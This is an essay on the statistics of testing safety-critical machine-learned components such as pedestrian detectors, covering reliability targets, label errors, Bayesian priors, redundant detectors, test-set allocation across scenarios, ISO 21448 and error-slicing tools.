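The long-standing target in civil aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why this is less extreme than it sounds. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one catastrophic failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the zero-failure rule, demonstrating this rate with 95 per cent confidence takes about three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years of continuous operation for a single unit.

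Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) uses a limit ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. If the system handles ten inputs a second, it can fail on at most 2.8 inputs in 10¹⁵. To support such a claim, a test dataset would need about 10¹⁵ independent, correctly labelled cases.

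Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. For an observer with no prior opinion about a program that has run for a time T without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t is

T ÷ (T + t)

When t equals T, the chance is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and an observer who wants an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours must first observe a billion.

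Repairing faults as they appear does not shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which one program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first bug was removed and on 0.08 per cent after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation limit after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures are found early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

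Neither paper gives a universal limit to what testing can show. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Butler and Finelli themselves calculate that a system with one input a day would need only about 1.3 years of testing if a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second. What testing can show also depends heavily on the requirement. SMIRK's developers had to show that its detector missed no more than 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres, and a few hundred independent cases can be enough to test a claim of that size.

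### The same arithmetic in road miles

In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The table gives the distances for this and two more demanding claims.

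| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, after a test with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers, with an 80% chance that the test shows it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

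The required mileages in the columns for injuries and crashes are much lower than those in the column for deaths. A company can collect a few million miles before it sells a car, so road testing can support a claim about crashes even when it cannot support one about deaths. The first row is a lower bound, though. Google's test cars had 11 crashes, most of them minor, in about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

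The calculation assumes that a failure is equally likely in every mile and that the human rate is fixed and known. Kalra and Paddock point out that the human rate had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and that allowing for this uncertainty would take still more driving. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objects that RAND's model, like similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, uses the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection applies to RAND's larger figures but not to the 275 million miles, which come from the binomial distribution. Correcting the larger figures does not necessarily reduce the driving required. Kalra and Paddock's simplest estimate for showing a death rate 20 per cent below the human one, which gives the test only an even chance of success, is 5 billion miles. Recalculated with the Poisson distribution,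 which suits rare events, the estimate is roughly 6 billion.

Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculates that a larger fleet of 10,000 cars would cover the 275 million miles in only six weeks. But a fleet that size on public roads is close to a commercial service, and the public bears the risk while the evidence is collected. The miles also count as evidence only while the software and the roads stay much the same.

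### Wrong labels

Adding test cases does not help if the expected answers are wrong. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to their earlier argument and found that cheap, fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Doubts about the test oracle, the means of deciding whether each output is correct, then became more important. For a pedestrian detector, the oracle is the labels.

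Suppose that a detector has to say whether each image contains a pedestrian, and that 1 per cent of the labels are wrong. If the detector's errors and the labelling errors are unrelated, the measured error rate is

e × (1 − q) + (1 − e) × q

where e is the detector's true error rate and q the share of wrong labels. A perfect detector scores 1 per cent. One with a true error rate of 0.1 per cent scores 1.098 per cent. If the share of wrong labels were 0.9 per cent instead, that second detector would score 0.998 per cent and look marginally better than the perfect one. The team cannot read an error rate of 0.1 per cent off the test unless it knows the share of wrong labels very precisely. Estimating that share to within 0.02 percentage points takes about 950,000 randomly chosen labels, each checked by someone who makes practically no mistakes.

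Label errors also make the zero-failure rule useless. If 1 per cent of the labels are wrong, even a perfect detector would appear to fail about 30 times in 2,995 cases.

A less laborious remedy is to have experts re-examine every case where the detector and the label disagree. In 10,000 cases, a detector with a true error rate of 0.1 per cent would produce about 110 disagreements, about 100 of them labelling errors. Experts could review these in an afternoon and recover most of the lost precision. But they would never see the cases where the detector and the labeller made the same mistake. If both overlooked 20 more people in dark clothing at the edge of the road, the true error rate would be 0.3 per cent, but the review would still give a rate of 0.1 per cent. Such people are hard for anyone to see, so the overlap is likely. A simulator avoids labelling mistakes of this kind because it records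 where it has placed every pedestrian, but the team then depends on how faithfully it draws them.

### Adding what engineers believed before the test

One reply is that no assessor starts from complete ignorance. Before a road test, for example, a car maker already has design reviews, earlier products and laboratory results. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) object that earlier calculations of the miles needed ignored such knowledge, and that using it could bring substantial advantages if the design gives strong grounds to expect safety.

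Prior knowledge is hard to use without exaggerating it. Bayesian statistics requires a complete prior distribution, a degree of belief for every possible failure probability, but an engineer can usually defend only one or two statements. A distribution that an analyst picks for mathematical convenience may put a lot of belief on very low failure probabilities that nobody has argued for. *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies conservative Bayesian inference to autonomous vehicles. This method avoids the problem by working from limited prior knowledge.

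A simple version shows the principle. Engineers want to claim that the failure probability is at most 0.001. Before the test, they are prepared to defend one statement, that with probability θ it is at most 0.0001. Many distributions fit that statement, and the assessor uses the one that gives the least support to the claim. It places all of θ at exactly 0.0001 and the rest of the belief just above 0.001, where the component breaks the limit but has the best chance of getting through the test. After n cases without a failure, confidence in the claim is

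θ × 0.9999ⁿ ÷ (θ × 0.9999ⁿ + (1 − θ) × 0.999ⁿ)

| Belief before the test that the failure probability is at most 0.0001 | Failure-free cases for 95% confidence in 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

The zero-failure rule requires 2,995 test cases. Engineers who start with a 50 per cent belief that the component is good need just as many, while those who start at 90 per cent need nearly three-quarters fewer. Those who start at 95 per cent have already assumed what they set out to show. The comparison with the rule is loose, because its confidence level is a different kind of probability from a belief about the component.

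The method reduces the testing needed to verify moderate failure limits, but not enough to make the aviation requirement practical to verify. If engineers are already 90 per cent sure that a system fails less than once in ten billion hours, they still need 830 million failure-free hours, or about 95,000 years, to be 95 per cent sure that it fails less than once in a billion hours. Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too high to verify in practice, and claim only that the method supports sound arguments for certain ranges of requirements and prior beliefs.

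The argument then depends on where the 90 per cent comes from. Littlewood and Strigini consider a developer whose method has succeeded on all n earlier projects. An observer with no other information should put the chance of success on the next one at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), which reaches 90 per cent after eight successes. In the example, the developer would need eight earlier detectors known to fail less than once in 10,000 cases, and a reason to think the new one is similar. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, and changing the training data makes the comparison even harder. Dong and colleagues offer their robustness results as another source of prior knowledge, but those results also depend on assumptions.

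An assessor may reasonably believe that a small, carefully developed conventional program has some chance of containing no faults, but nobody can believe this of a machine-learned pedestrian detector.

If the test produces even one failure, the least favourable distribution may place all of θ on a failure probability of zero. The failure has ruled out that value, so the engineers' belief gives them no support. They then also have to defend a statement about the lowest credible failure probability.

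### Sharing the burden between two channels

Engineers can also design the system to depend less on the component. Suppose a car brakes if either of two detectors identifies a pedestrian. If the detectors fail independently and each misses one pedestrian in 1,000, the car misses one in a million. Testing each detector to one miss in 1,000 takes 2,995 failure-free cases, while testing the pair together to one in a million would take about three million.

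This argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that the detectors fail independently. The invented detector A misses 2.2 per cent of pedestrians overall. If a second detector with the same miss rate is added, multiplying the two rates gives an estimated miss rate of 0.048 per cent for the car. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

| Second detector | Pedestrians that both miss |
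|---|---|
| Fails independently of A, with the same miss rate in every scenario | 0.048% |
| Has A's miss rate in each scenario and fails independently within it | 0.163% |
| As above, but misses the same people as A on rainy nights | 0.643% |
| Misses the same people as A in every scenario | 2.2% |
| Is weak where A is strong | 0.032% |

In the second row, the detectors have no fault in common, but rainy nights are difficult for both. Each misses 20 per cent of pedestrians then, so both miss the same pedestrian 4 per cent of the time. Rainy nights make up 3 per cent of use and contribute 0.12 of the 0.163 percentage points. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same effect in conventional software. When one version fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so a second version is more likely than usual to fail on it too.

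If the detectors also miss the same people on rainy nights, the result is 13 times worse than the figure from simple multiplication. Two networks trained on the same images could easily behave like this, because those images show few people with umbrellas under street lamps. The last row is for a detector, perhaps one using a thermal camera, that misses 2.8 per cent of pedestrians on clear days, 1 per cent on rainy days and rainy nights, and 0.5 per cent on clear nights. Its average is no better than A's, but pairing it with A works far better than pairing A with a detector that fails in the same conditions.

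Evidence from conventional software on the value of using several versions is mixed. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 separately written versions of a program each ran on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini review such work in *Modelling software design diversity* and still find clear evidence that using several versions gives some gain in reliability over using one.

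Testing can expose dependence between two detectors when failures are common. If A and its partner each miss 40 of 200 pedestrians on rainy nights, independence predicts about eight joint misses and complete overlap gives 40, so 200 cases are enough to tell the two apart. The test team should therefore run both detectors on the same pedestrians and report the joint misses by scenario. This no longer works when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli take two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours, and so would fail together once in ten billion hours if they were independent. If the true rate of joint failure were a thousand times higher, a century of testing would most likely still show none. *Design for Validation*, a paper on aircraft electronics, concludes from such problems that a system's reliability should not depend directly on a quantity that nobody can determine accurately.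 The overlap between the failures of two very reliable channels is such a quantity.

Using two channels also has a drawback, because a car that brakes when either detector fires will brake for the false alarms of both. SMIRK's second network had the opposite effect, reducing false alarms but increasing the risk of missed detections.

### Monitors and modest claims

A runtime monitor checks a component while the system is in use and intervenes when something appears wrong. Littlewood and Strigini recommend making such monitors as independent as possible of the main controls, and keeping safety functions in separate, simple subsystems that engineers can analyse. For example, a few lines of ordinary code could limit how long the car brakes hard based on camera data alone. This would reduce the harm from a false detection without requiring the monitor to identify whether the object is a person.

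Missed pedestrians are harder to guard against, because the monitor has to pick up someone the detector did not. A radar may do so. A second network that flags unfamiliar images is itself a learned component, so its developers need test data to show which images it flags.

British nuclear regulators did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, according to guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini quote. If a reactor needs a shutdown function that fails only once in ten million demands, its designers have to get the remaining factor of 1,000 from separate equipment and argue that this equipment will not fail on the same occasions as the software.

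### Proving part of the behaviour

Mathematical proof can cover more inputs than any test. For a network that reads handwritten digits, engineers can take one image of 28 × 28 pixels and ask whether changing each pixel by up to two shades of grey could alter the answer. Each pixel has five possible values, which makes about 10⁵⁴⁸ images. Without sampling, a program called a solver either proves that no image in this set changes the answer or finds one that does.

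Dong and colleagues name scale as the main limitation of this approach. The work grows quickly with the size of the network and the number of inputs. In a common type of network, each internal unit is either on or off, so 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations. Solvers can rule out most of these in groups, but they work better on a small network that takes a handful of flight measurements as input than on one that takes a camera image. Dong and colleagues add that a yes-or-no answer is often not what engineers need, since hardly any network withstands every possible change and practical systems can tolerate some risk.

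The proof also covers only small changes to images that someone has already labelled. It gives no assurance about a digit in unfamiliar handwriting or, for a car's detector, a pedestrian unlike any in the dataset. Engineers cannot use a solver to prove that a detector marks every pedestrian, because nobody has written a mathematical definition of a pedestrian. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that proofs in general apply to a formal description of a product and its surroundings rather than to the product in the real world. In 2011, they complained that nobody was collecting evidence on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

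Proof is more useful for the ordinary code around the network. Littlewood and Strigini note, for example, that one can prove a system produces a certain output only when two modules agree. Engineers could similarly prove that the braking software sends the brake command within a tenth of a second whenever either detector marks a pedestrian in the car's path. They would then no longer have to test that step in every scenario, but would still have to measure how often both detectors miss the same person.

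## Equal shares or true shares of each scenario

The test team has to decide how many cases to collect from each operating scenario. It can collect cases in proportion to how often each scenario occurs in operation, which makes the dataset representative, or collect the same number from each, which makes it balanced.

In the example of the two pedestrian detectors, clear days make up 70 per cent of use but only 25 per cent of a balanced dataset. No other scenario loses cases, so the total variation distance between the two sets of shares is 0.45. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

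0.70 × ln(0.70 ÷ 0.25) + 0.15 × ln(0.15 ÷ 0.25) + 0.12 × ln(0.12 ÷ 0.25) + 0.03 × ln(0.03 ÷ 0.25) = 0.49

Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center proposed a scale on which a divergence between 0.30 and 0.50 is poor and weakens the claim that the data are representative.

That rating depends on the base of the logarithm the team uses. In base 2, the same divergence is 0.71, which counts as a failure. Stefani and colleagues apply their scale to one factor at a time, not to combinations. Half of the balanced dataset shows rain, compared with 18 per cent of real use, and half shows night, compared with 15 per cent. The divergence is 0.22 for weather and 0.27 for time of day. Both values are only moderate, and for moderate values Stefani and colleagues recommend collecting more data where it is lacking. None of these ratings reflects how well the team can measure the detector's miss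 rates with the dataset.

### Dividing 4,000 test cases

Suppose that the team can afford to label 4,000 independent cases for detector A. In stratified sampling, it fixes the number of cases for each scenario in advance and draws them at random within the scenario. It then weights the measured miss rates by the true shares. The standard error of the result is

√(w₁²f₁(1 − f₁)/n₁ + … + wₖ²fₖ(1 − fₖ)/nₖ)

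where w is a scenario's share of use, f the miss rate in it and n the number of test cases it receives. In each term, f(1 − f)/n is the square of the standard error of that scenario's own miss rate. The factor w² appears because an error of one point on rainy nights, which make up 3 per cent of use, moves the overall figure by only 0.03 points.

The team can also choose the numbers that make this standard error as small as possible. One more case in a scenario lowers the squared standard error by about w²f(1 − f)/n². If the reduction is larger on clear nights than on clear days, the team gains by moving a case from day to night, and it can go on doing so until the reduction is the same everywhere. At that point, the number of cases in each scenario is proportional to

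w × √(f(1 − f))

This division is called Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman. For detector A, the four values are 0.070, 0.021, 0.026 and 0.012, so rainy nights get about 9 per cent of the cases, as in the earlier example with 10,000 labels. The table compares the three divisions, with standard errors in percentage points.

| Division | Clear day | Rainy day | Clear night | Rainy night | Standard error, overall miss rate | Standard error, rainy-night miss rate |
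|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True shares | 2,800 | 600 | 480 | 120 | 0.23 | 3.7 |
| Equal shares, reweighted | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| Neyman allocation | 2,163 | 652 | 812 | 373 | 0.20 | 2.1 |

True shares and equal shares give similar standard errors overall, but not for rainy nights. For a rainy-night miss rate of 20 per cent, the team's 95 per cent range runs from about 13 to 27 per cent with true shares and from 17.5 to 22.5 per cent with equal shares.

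The choice between equal and true shares matters when the car maker compares A's rainy-night miss rate with B's 30 per cent. If the team tests each detector on its own set of 4,000 cases with true shares, the standard error of the difference is about 5.6 points, and the test has slightly less than an even chance of showing a statistically significant gap. With equal shares, the standard error is 1.9 points and the test will almost always show the gap.

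A test of 4,000 cases is too small to reveal B's overall lead of 0.05 points, however the team divides the cases. A representative test would need about 600,000 cases per detector for even a 50 per cent chance of showing it. In this example, true shares therefore make the overall comparison slightly more precise, but not precise enough to show which detector is better.

### What reweighting costs

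Reweighting a balanced test set means counting each case by its scenario's true share divided by its share of the test set. A clear-day case counts as 0.70 ÷ 0.25 = 2.8 cases, and a rainy-night case as 0.03 ÷ 0.25 = 0.12. On average, detector A will miss 10 pedestrians on clear days, 20 on rainy days, 50 on clear nights and 200 on rainy nights:

10 × 2.8 + 20 × 0.6 + 50 × 0.48 + 200 × 0.12 = 88

Dividing 88 by 4,000 gives 2.2 per cent, the correct failure probability. Without the weights, the team would count 280 misses and report 7 per cent.

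The unweighted figure can also lead developers to fix the wrong fault. Suppose that one change to A would cut its miss rate on clear days from 1 to 0.5 per cent, and another would cut its rainy-night rate from 20 to 18 per cent. The first would prevent 35 misses per 10,000 pedestrians encountered in use, and the second only 6. But the first would lower the unweighted average by only 0.125 percentage points and the second by 0.5, so developers who aimed to lower that average would prefer the less useful change.

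If the team reweights the results, it needs only about 4,800 balanced cases to match the overall precision of 4,000 representative ones. But it would need more than 33,000 representative cases to obtain 1,000 rainy nights.

The disadvantage of equal shares is this small partly because A does worst in the rarer scenarios, where the balanced set has extra cases. If A missed the same percentage of pedestrians in every scenario, equal shares would need 2.1 times as many cases as true shares for the same overall precision. This factor is the number of scenarios multiplied by the sum of the squared true shares, so it is large when there are many scenarios and one is very common. With 32 scenarios, one making up 70 per cent of use and the others dividing the rest evenly, the factor is about 16.

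A team with a long list of scenarios can largely avoid this drawback by setting a minimum number of cases for the scenarios that concern it and dividing the rest by Neyman allocation. If it reserves 1,000 of the 4,000 cases for rainy nights, the standard error is 1.3 points for rainy nights and 0.22 points overall. Both errors are lower than with true shares.

A team might estimate the miss rates for a Neyman allocation from a few hundred pilot cases. If the team instead assumes the same rate in every scenario, the formula returns the true shares. If the pilot finds no misses in a scenario, the formula gives that scenario no cases, which is another reason to set a minimum number of cases per scenario.

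A test set with equal shares of each scenario can give an accurate overall estimate, as long as the team records the scenario of every case and the cases within each scenario are typical of it.

### Coverage and uniformity in the Japanese guideline

The Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline from Japan's AIST treats the conflict as one between "coverage" and "uniformity". Coverage means having enough data for every situation the designers have identified. Uniformity here means true shares rather than equal ones.

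AIST accepts that a team may be unable to have both. In its example, an event happens once in a million inputs, and developers need 100 training examples of it. A dataset with true shares would then need 100 million examples, which AIST considers unacceptable in most projects.

AIST's advice on snow in Tokyo follows from a general rule. Where safety is the main concern, developers may prioritize rare, high-risk situations, and therefore coverage. Where average performance matters most, AIST tends to favour uniformity. For fairness, the choice depends on which kind of fairness the system needs. AIST gives no formula for balancing coverage against uniformity.

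Most of this argument concerns training data. Training fits one set of parameters to all the examples, so extra snow scenes may change how the component behaves in sunshine. Extra snow scenes in a test set do not change the component, and the team can correct for them by weighting the results. AIST notes that the training and test stages may need data with different characteristics. It also says that coverage mainly concerns test and validation data, and it asks teams to consider coverage when they prepare a test set, while allowing the training set to have a different distribution. Its advice on test data therefore favors balance more than the discussion of uniformity suggests.

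Under AIST's detailed requirements for uniformity, too, a safety team's main task is to make sure that rare dangers are not missing from the data. AIST grades its requirements by how much safety or performance a system needs. At the lowest safety level with a requirement for uniformity, developers must check that they have enough data for risky cases. At the next two levels, they must also use the estimated probability of each risk to plan how much data to collect for it. AIST asks them to compare the whole dataset with the expected frequencies only in its requirements for performance and fairness.

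AIST's coverage requirements also resemble the conditions for stratified sampling. Developers must have enough cases in every situation and unbiased samples within each one. At stricter levels, they check the features they did not use to define the situation. For a "rainy night" situation, for example, a team might check whether nearly all the images come from one kind of street. If a team cannot find enough data for a rare situation, AIST lets it adopt a looser standard of coverage, provided that it records what tests of the whole system must then check.

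The fourth edition, AIST's *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2023), leaves this position essentially unchanged. It increases the number of internal quality characteristics from nine to 14 but repeats the argument about rare cases and average performance, including the one-in-a-million example. It also warns that generative AI tends to favour the majority of its data, so repeated training on its output can reduce diversity. This warning is relevant to teams that fill rare scenarios with generated images. The edition appeared in Japanese in December 2023, and AIST lists the English translation as forthcoming.

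In both editions of its guideline, AIST sets firm coverage requirements for only level 1 of the four highest safety levels, 1 to 4. For levels 2 to 4, which matter most for safety-critical software, it says it will consider what to add.

### Disagreements that remain after reweighting

Reweighting does more to settle how many cases to collect than how to use the results. Engineers can agree on a dataset with 1,000 cases per scenario and still disagree about which detector to install.

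Reweighting requires an operational profile, which the car maker may not have. A team that reports the plain average instead is still choosing weights, because it in effect assumes that a quarter of all pedestrian encounters happen on rainy nights. An engineer who favours true shares can reasonably argue that even a rough estimate of 3 per cent is better.

But uncertainty about the profile is a good reason to collect equal shares. Suppose the taxi fleet that works mainly at night wants to use the car maker's results for detector A, whose failure probability in the fleet is 6.3 per cent. After the results are reweighted to the fleet's profile, the standard error is 0.81 percentage points if the car maker divided its 4,000 cases by the true shares for ordinary cars, 0.56 if it used its Neyman allocation, and 0.46 if it used equal shares. The true-share set gives the least precise estimate because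 it has only 600 night cases, although the fleet meets three-quarters of its pedestrians at night.

Counting encounters in the places where the cars will operate would settle this disagreement. With clear days at 70 per cent of use, B has the lower failure probability only if rainy nights make up less than 3.5 per cent. Estimating a share of 3 per cent to within half a percentage point takes about 4,500 independent encounters. This is far less work than a test of the same size, because someone has to record the weather and time of each encounter but not check whether the detector was right. If rainy nights turned out to be 2 or 5 per cent of encounters, the choice by failure probability would be clear.

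**Severity of harm.** Even a perfectly known profile gives the frequency of misses, not the harm they cause. A team can include harm by giving each scenario a severity s, the average harm from one miss, and adding up

w × f × s

over all scenarios. Per 10,000 pedestrians, B misses 35 fewer than A on clear days and 30 more on rainy nights. A is therefore the less harmful detector as soon as a miss on a rainy night does 35 ÷ 30 = 1.17 times as much harm as one on a clear day. A difference of 17 per cent is small, and slippery roads and poor visibility for the driver could easily produce it.

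By the same calculation, using the unweighted average of a balanced test amounts to treating a rainy-night miss as 70 ÷ 3, or about 23, times as harmful as a clear-day miss, only because rainy nights are rarer. An engineer might defend a large severity weight for a particular danger, but rarity alone does not justify one.

To estimate severity, the team needs to know how often a miss leads to a collision and how badly the collision injures the pedestrian. It could estimate the collision rate by replaying the same misses in whole-vehicle simulations on dry and wet roads, with realistic driver reactions. Hospital and police records of pedestrian accidents, broken down by light and road surface, would help it estimate how severe the injuries are. SMIRK's developers used shares of fatal accidents to set the mix of people in their data, but these shares are less suitable as severity weights. They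 already combine how often people are on the road with how often human drivers hit them, and a detector may make its mistakes in different situations than human drivers do.

Once the team has these estimates, it can use them to plan the test by replacing w with w × s in the Neyman allocation formula. Someone must still decide how many serious injuries count as much as one death, because that cannot be determined from accident records.

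Engineers disagree about whether a component may fail more often in rare scenarios. Those who minimise total harm will accept a high miss rate on rainy nights if reducing it would cause more harm on clear days. Engineers who set a pass mark for every scenario will not accept it, and a more accurate average does not resolve the disagreement.

The disagreement matters less if everyone walks in all conditions in about the same proportions, because A's average miss rate of 2.2 per cent then describes each person's risk. It matters more if the same people are always out at night. In the example, four-fifths of night-time encounters are in clear weather and one-fifth in rain. For a night-shift worker who meets cars only at night, A's miss rate would be 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8 per cent, compared with about 1.2 per cent for someone who walks only by day.

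Travel surveys could show how many people are in the night worker's position, and trials of improved detectors could show whether fewer misses on rainy nights mean more on clear days. If developers can avoid this trade-off, the conflict largely disappears. If they cannot, choosing A over B means accepting five more misses per 10,000 pedestrians overall in exchange for 30 fewer on rainy nights, and a regulator or the public has to decide whether that is acceptable.

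## Whether the scenarios that matter can be listed in advance

Before a team can give each operating scenario an equal or a true share of the test cases, someone has to list the scenarios. If the list leaves out fog, a balanced dataset reserves no cases for it, and a detector can pass in every listed scenario but fail in fog. If unlisted conditions make up a share u of use, the failure probability is

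F = (1 − u) × failure rate in listed conditions + u × failure rate in unlisted conditions

If a car meets 0.5 per cent of its pedestrians in fog, and the invented detector A misses 80 per cent of those, the detector's overall failure probability is about 2.6 per cent, compared with the 2.2 per cent calculated from the four listed scenarios.

Engineers who draw test cases at random from real use do not need a list, because unlisted conditions turn up in the sample as often as they do on the road. But this advantage helps little with rare conditions. A condition that affects one encounter in 10,000 has only about a 26 per cent chance of appearing at all in 3,000 random cases.

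### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, a car industry standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise without any part malfunctioning. For example, a car may hit a pedestrian because a low sun washes out the camera image and the network doesn't detect the person, though neither the camera nor the network is broken. The standard sorts scenarios by whether the engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The examples in the table are invented.

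| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Clear days, on which the detector meets its limit | Rainy nights, on which it misses 20% of pedestrians |
| **Unknown** | Light hail, which nobody considered but which causes no errors | People behind large umbrellas, whom nobody considered and the detector misses |

Engineers can deal with a known hazard by, for example, improving the component, adding a sensor or taking rainy nights out of the ODD, but they have to find an unknown hazard first. Under the standard, they do not have to find every unknown hazard, but they must argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

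Which scenarios a project can list in advance depends on who is on it. Ambulance drivers, road workers and accident investigators could describe many conditions that software engineers would not think of, so asking them may be the easiest way to extend the list.

### Starting from known weaknesses

In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) object that standards such as ISO 21448 require datasets to approximate the real world well but give no practical guidance on collecting them. Their proposal borrows from conventional software testing, where testers write tests to trigger known, recurring mistakes such as dividing by zero.

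They call a test dataset "good" if it gives the component problematic inputs that are likely to expose defects. It is "adequate" if it exposes defects of every class that the engineers have identified as safety-critical. The process has four steps:

1. The team chooses a measure or method and identifies the class of defect it addresses. Counting which pairs of conditions appear in the data, for example, addresses gaps in coverage of the ODD, while adding noise to images addresses sensitivity to noise.
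2. The team applies it to the dataset and collects new data if the result falls short of a target.
3. The team tests the component on the new data. If performance drops, the data have exposed a weakness. The team can set a threshold and leave out new data that expose none.
4. The team can then choose another measure and repeat the process for other classes of defect.

Sahu and Carlan tried the process on two networks, one that recognises stop signs and one that marks railway tracks in images. Collecting new images would have taken too many resources, so they altered existing ones. In the table, overlap is the area shared by the network's marking and the correct marking, divided by the total area the two cover, and averaged over the kinds of object.

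| Network | Test images | Result before | Result after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | Synthetic snow added | 3.33% missed | 32.6% missed |
| Stop signs | Altered to produce missing patterns of activity inside the network | 3.33% missed | 98.33% missed |
| Railway tracks | Synthetic fog added | 57.68% overlap | 43.87% overlap |
| Railway tracks | Random noise added | 57.89% overlap | Under 5% overlap |

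The fog result shows that a coverage figure cannot reveal a condition missing from the list of labels. Sahu and Carlan chose the labels for the railway images by hand, and the images contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs. But the only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, so the figure did not show that the images included no fog.

Engineers can reduce such omissions by working through prompts. Sahu and Carlan describe a method called CV-HAZOP, which combines physical properties with guide words. For example, combining the property "light source intensity" with the word "more" suggests overexposed objects. This helps people think of more conditions, though they still have to choose the properties.

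The case studies are better evidence that the networks are fragile than that the process finds hazards on real roads. Sahu and Carlan did not compare the synthetic snow and fog with real weather, and they leave open whether synthetic data can replace collected data. The stop-sign images with the 98.33 per cent miss rate may not resemble anything a camera would record. Sahu and Carlan want engineers to check whether such artificial failures could occur within the ODD.

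### Letting a program group the errors

A team can also look for unlisted conditions among the mistakes a component has already made. The radiologist who discovered the importance of chest drains did so by reviewing missed cases of collapsed lung. Programs for "slice discovery" try to automate this by grouping a model's errors and identifying what the images in each group share.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe a program that works in three steps:

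1. **Embed.** A network called CLIP, which has learned from images paired with text, turns each labelled test image into a list of numbers known as an embedding. Images with similar content get similar numbers. CLIP also does this for phrases, so a program can measure how well a phrase fits an image.
2. **Slice.** A statistical model assumes that the images come from a fixed number of groups, and searches for the groups that best explain the data. Each group has a typical embedding, a typical mix of correct labels and a typical mix of answers from the component. The model scores how well an image fits a group by

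   P(group) × P(embedding | group) × P(correct label | group)^γ × P(component's answer | group)^γ

If γ is zero, the program groups images only by what they show. A larger γ favours groups in which the component makes the same kind of mistake. To describe a group, the program averages its embeddings, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and picks the phrase closest to the result. In a group of missed pedestrians, the subtraction removes what they have in common with all pedestrians, so the chosen phrase might be "umbrella".

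Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 problems. In each, a model did poorly on a known group of examples because the group was rare in training, because the model could rely on a misleading cue, or because many of the labels were wrong. The data included photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity.

Domino identified the weak group in 36 per cent of the problems, compared with at most 23 per cent for earlier methods. In the tests on photographs, it ranked the group's exact name or a synonym first in 35 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of weakness. The name was among its top ten phrases in 49 to 57 per cent.

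Domino therefore missed nearly two-thirds of the weak groups, even though all of them were in the data. It was also less effective at finding weaknesses caused by misleading cues, the kind behind the chest drain failure. A simple method that sorted images by their correct label and the model's answer did better on these than Domino's grouping step. A team that suspects such a cue might do well to start by reading the missed cases, as the radiologist did.

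Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that their program, Domino, could give developers a false sense of security, and want them to keep testing on representative, accurately labelled data. Domino also cannot discover a condition if the developers have no images of it.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer program that looks for weaknesses in object detectors, which may fail on one person in an image and find the others. Some hypotheses about these weaknesses, such as "bicycle at night", come from a language model, and others come from descriptions of the test images. A second model scores how well each object fits each hypothesis. The program keeps a hypothesis if the detector's errors increase with the score.

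To test the program, three researchers examined the errors that several detectors made on about 12,000 images and defined 21 kinds of detection failure. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching objects to these kinds and to 21 others for a related task. On average, 73 per cent of the ten objects the program ranked highest for a failure belonged to the right group, compared with 63 per cent for the best earlier method.

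This test was easier than searching for unknown hazards. The researchers replaced all errors outside their defined groups with correct answers, which removed most of the distractions. They had also defined the groups by thinking about plausible causes, much as the language model generates its hypotheses, so finding a failure that would surprise both the researchers and the model could not count as a success.

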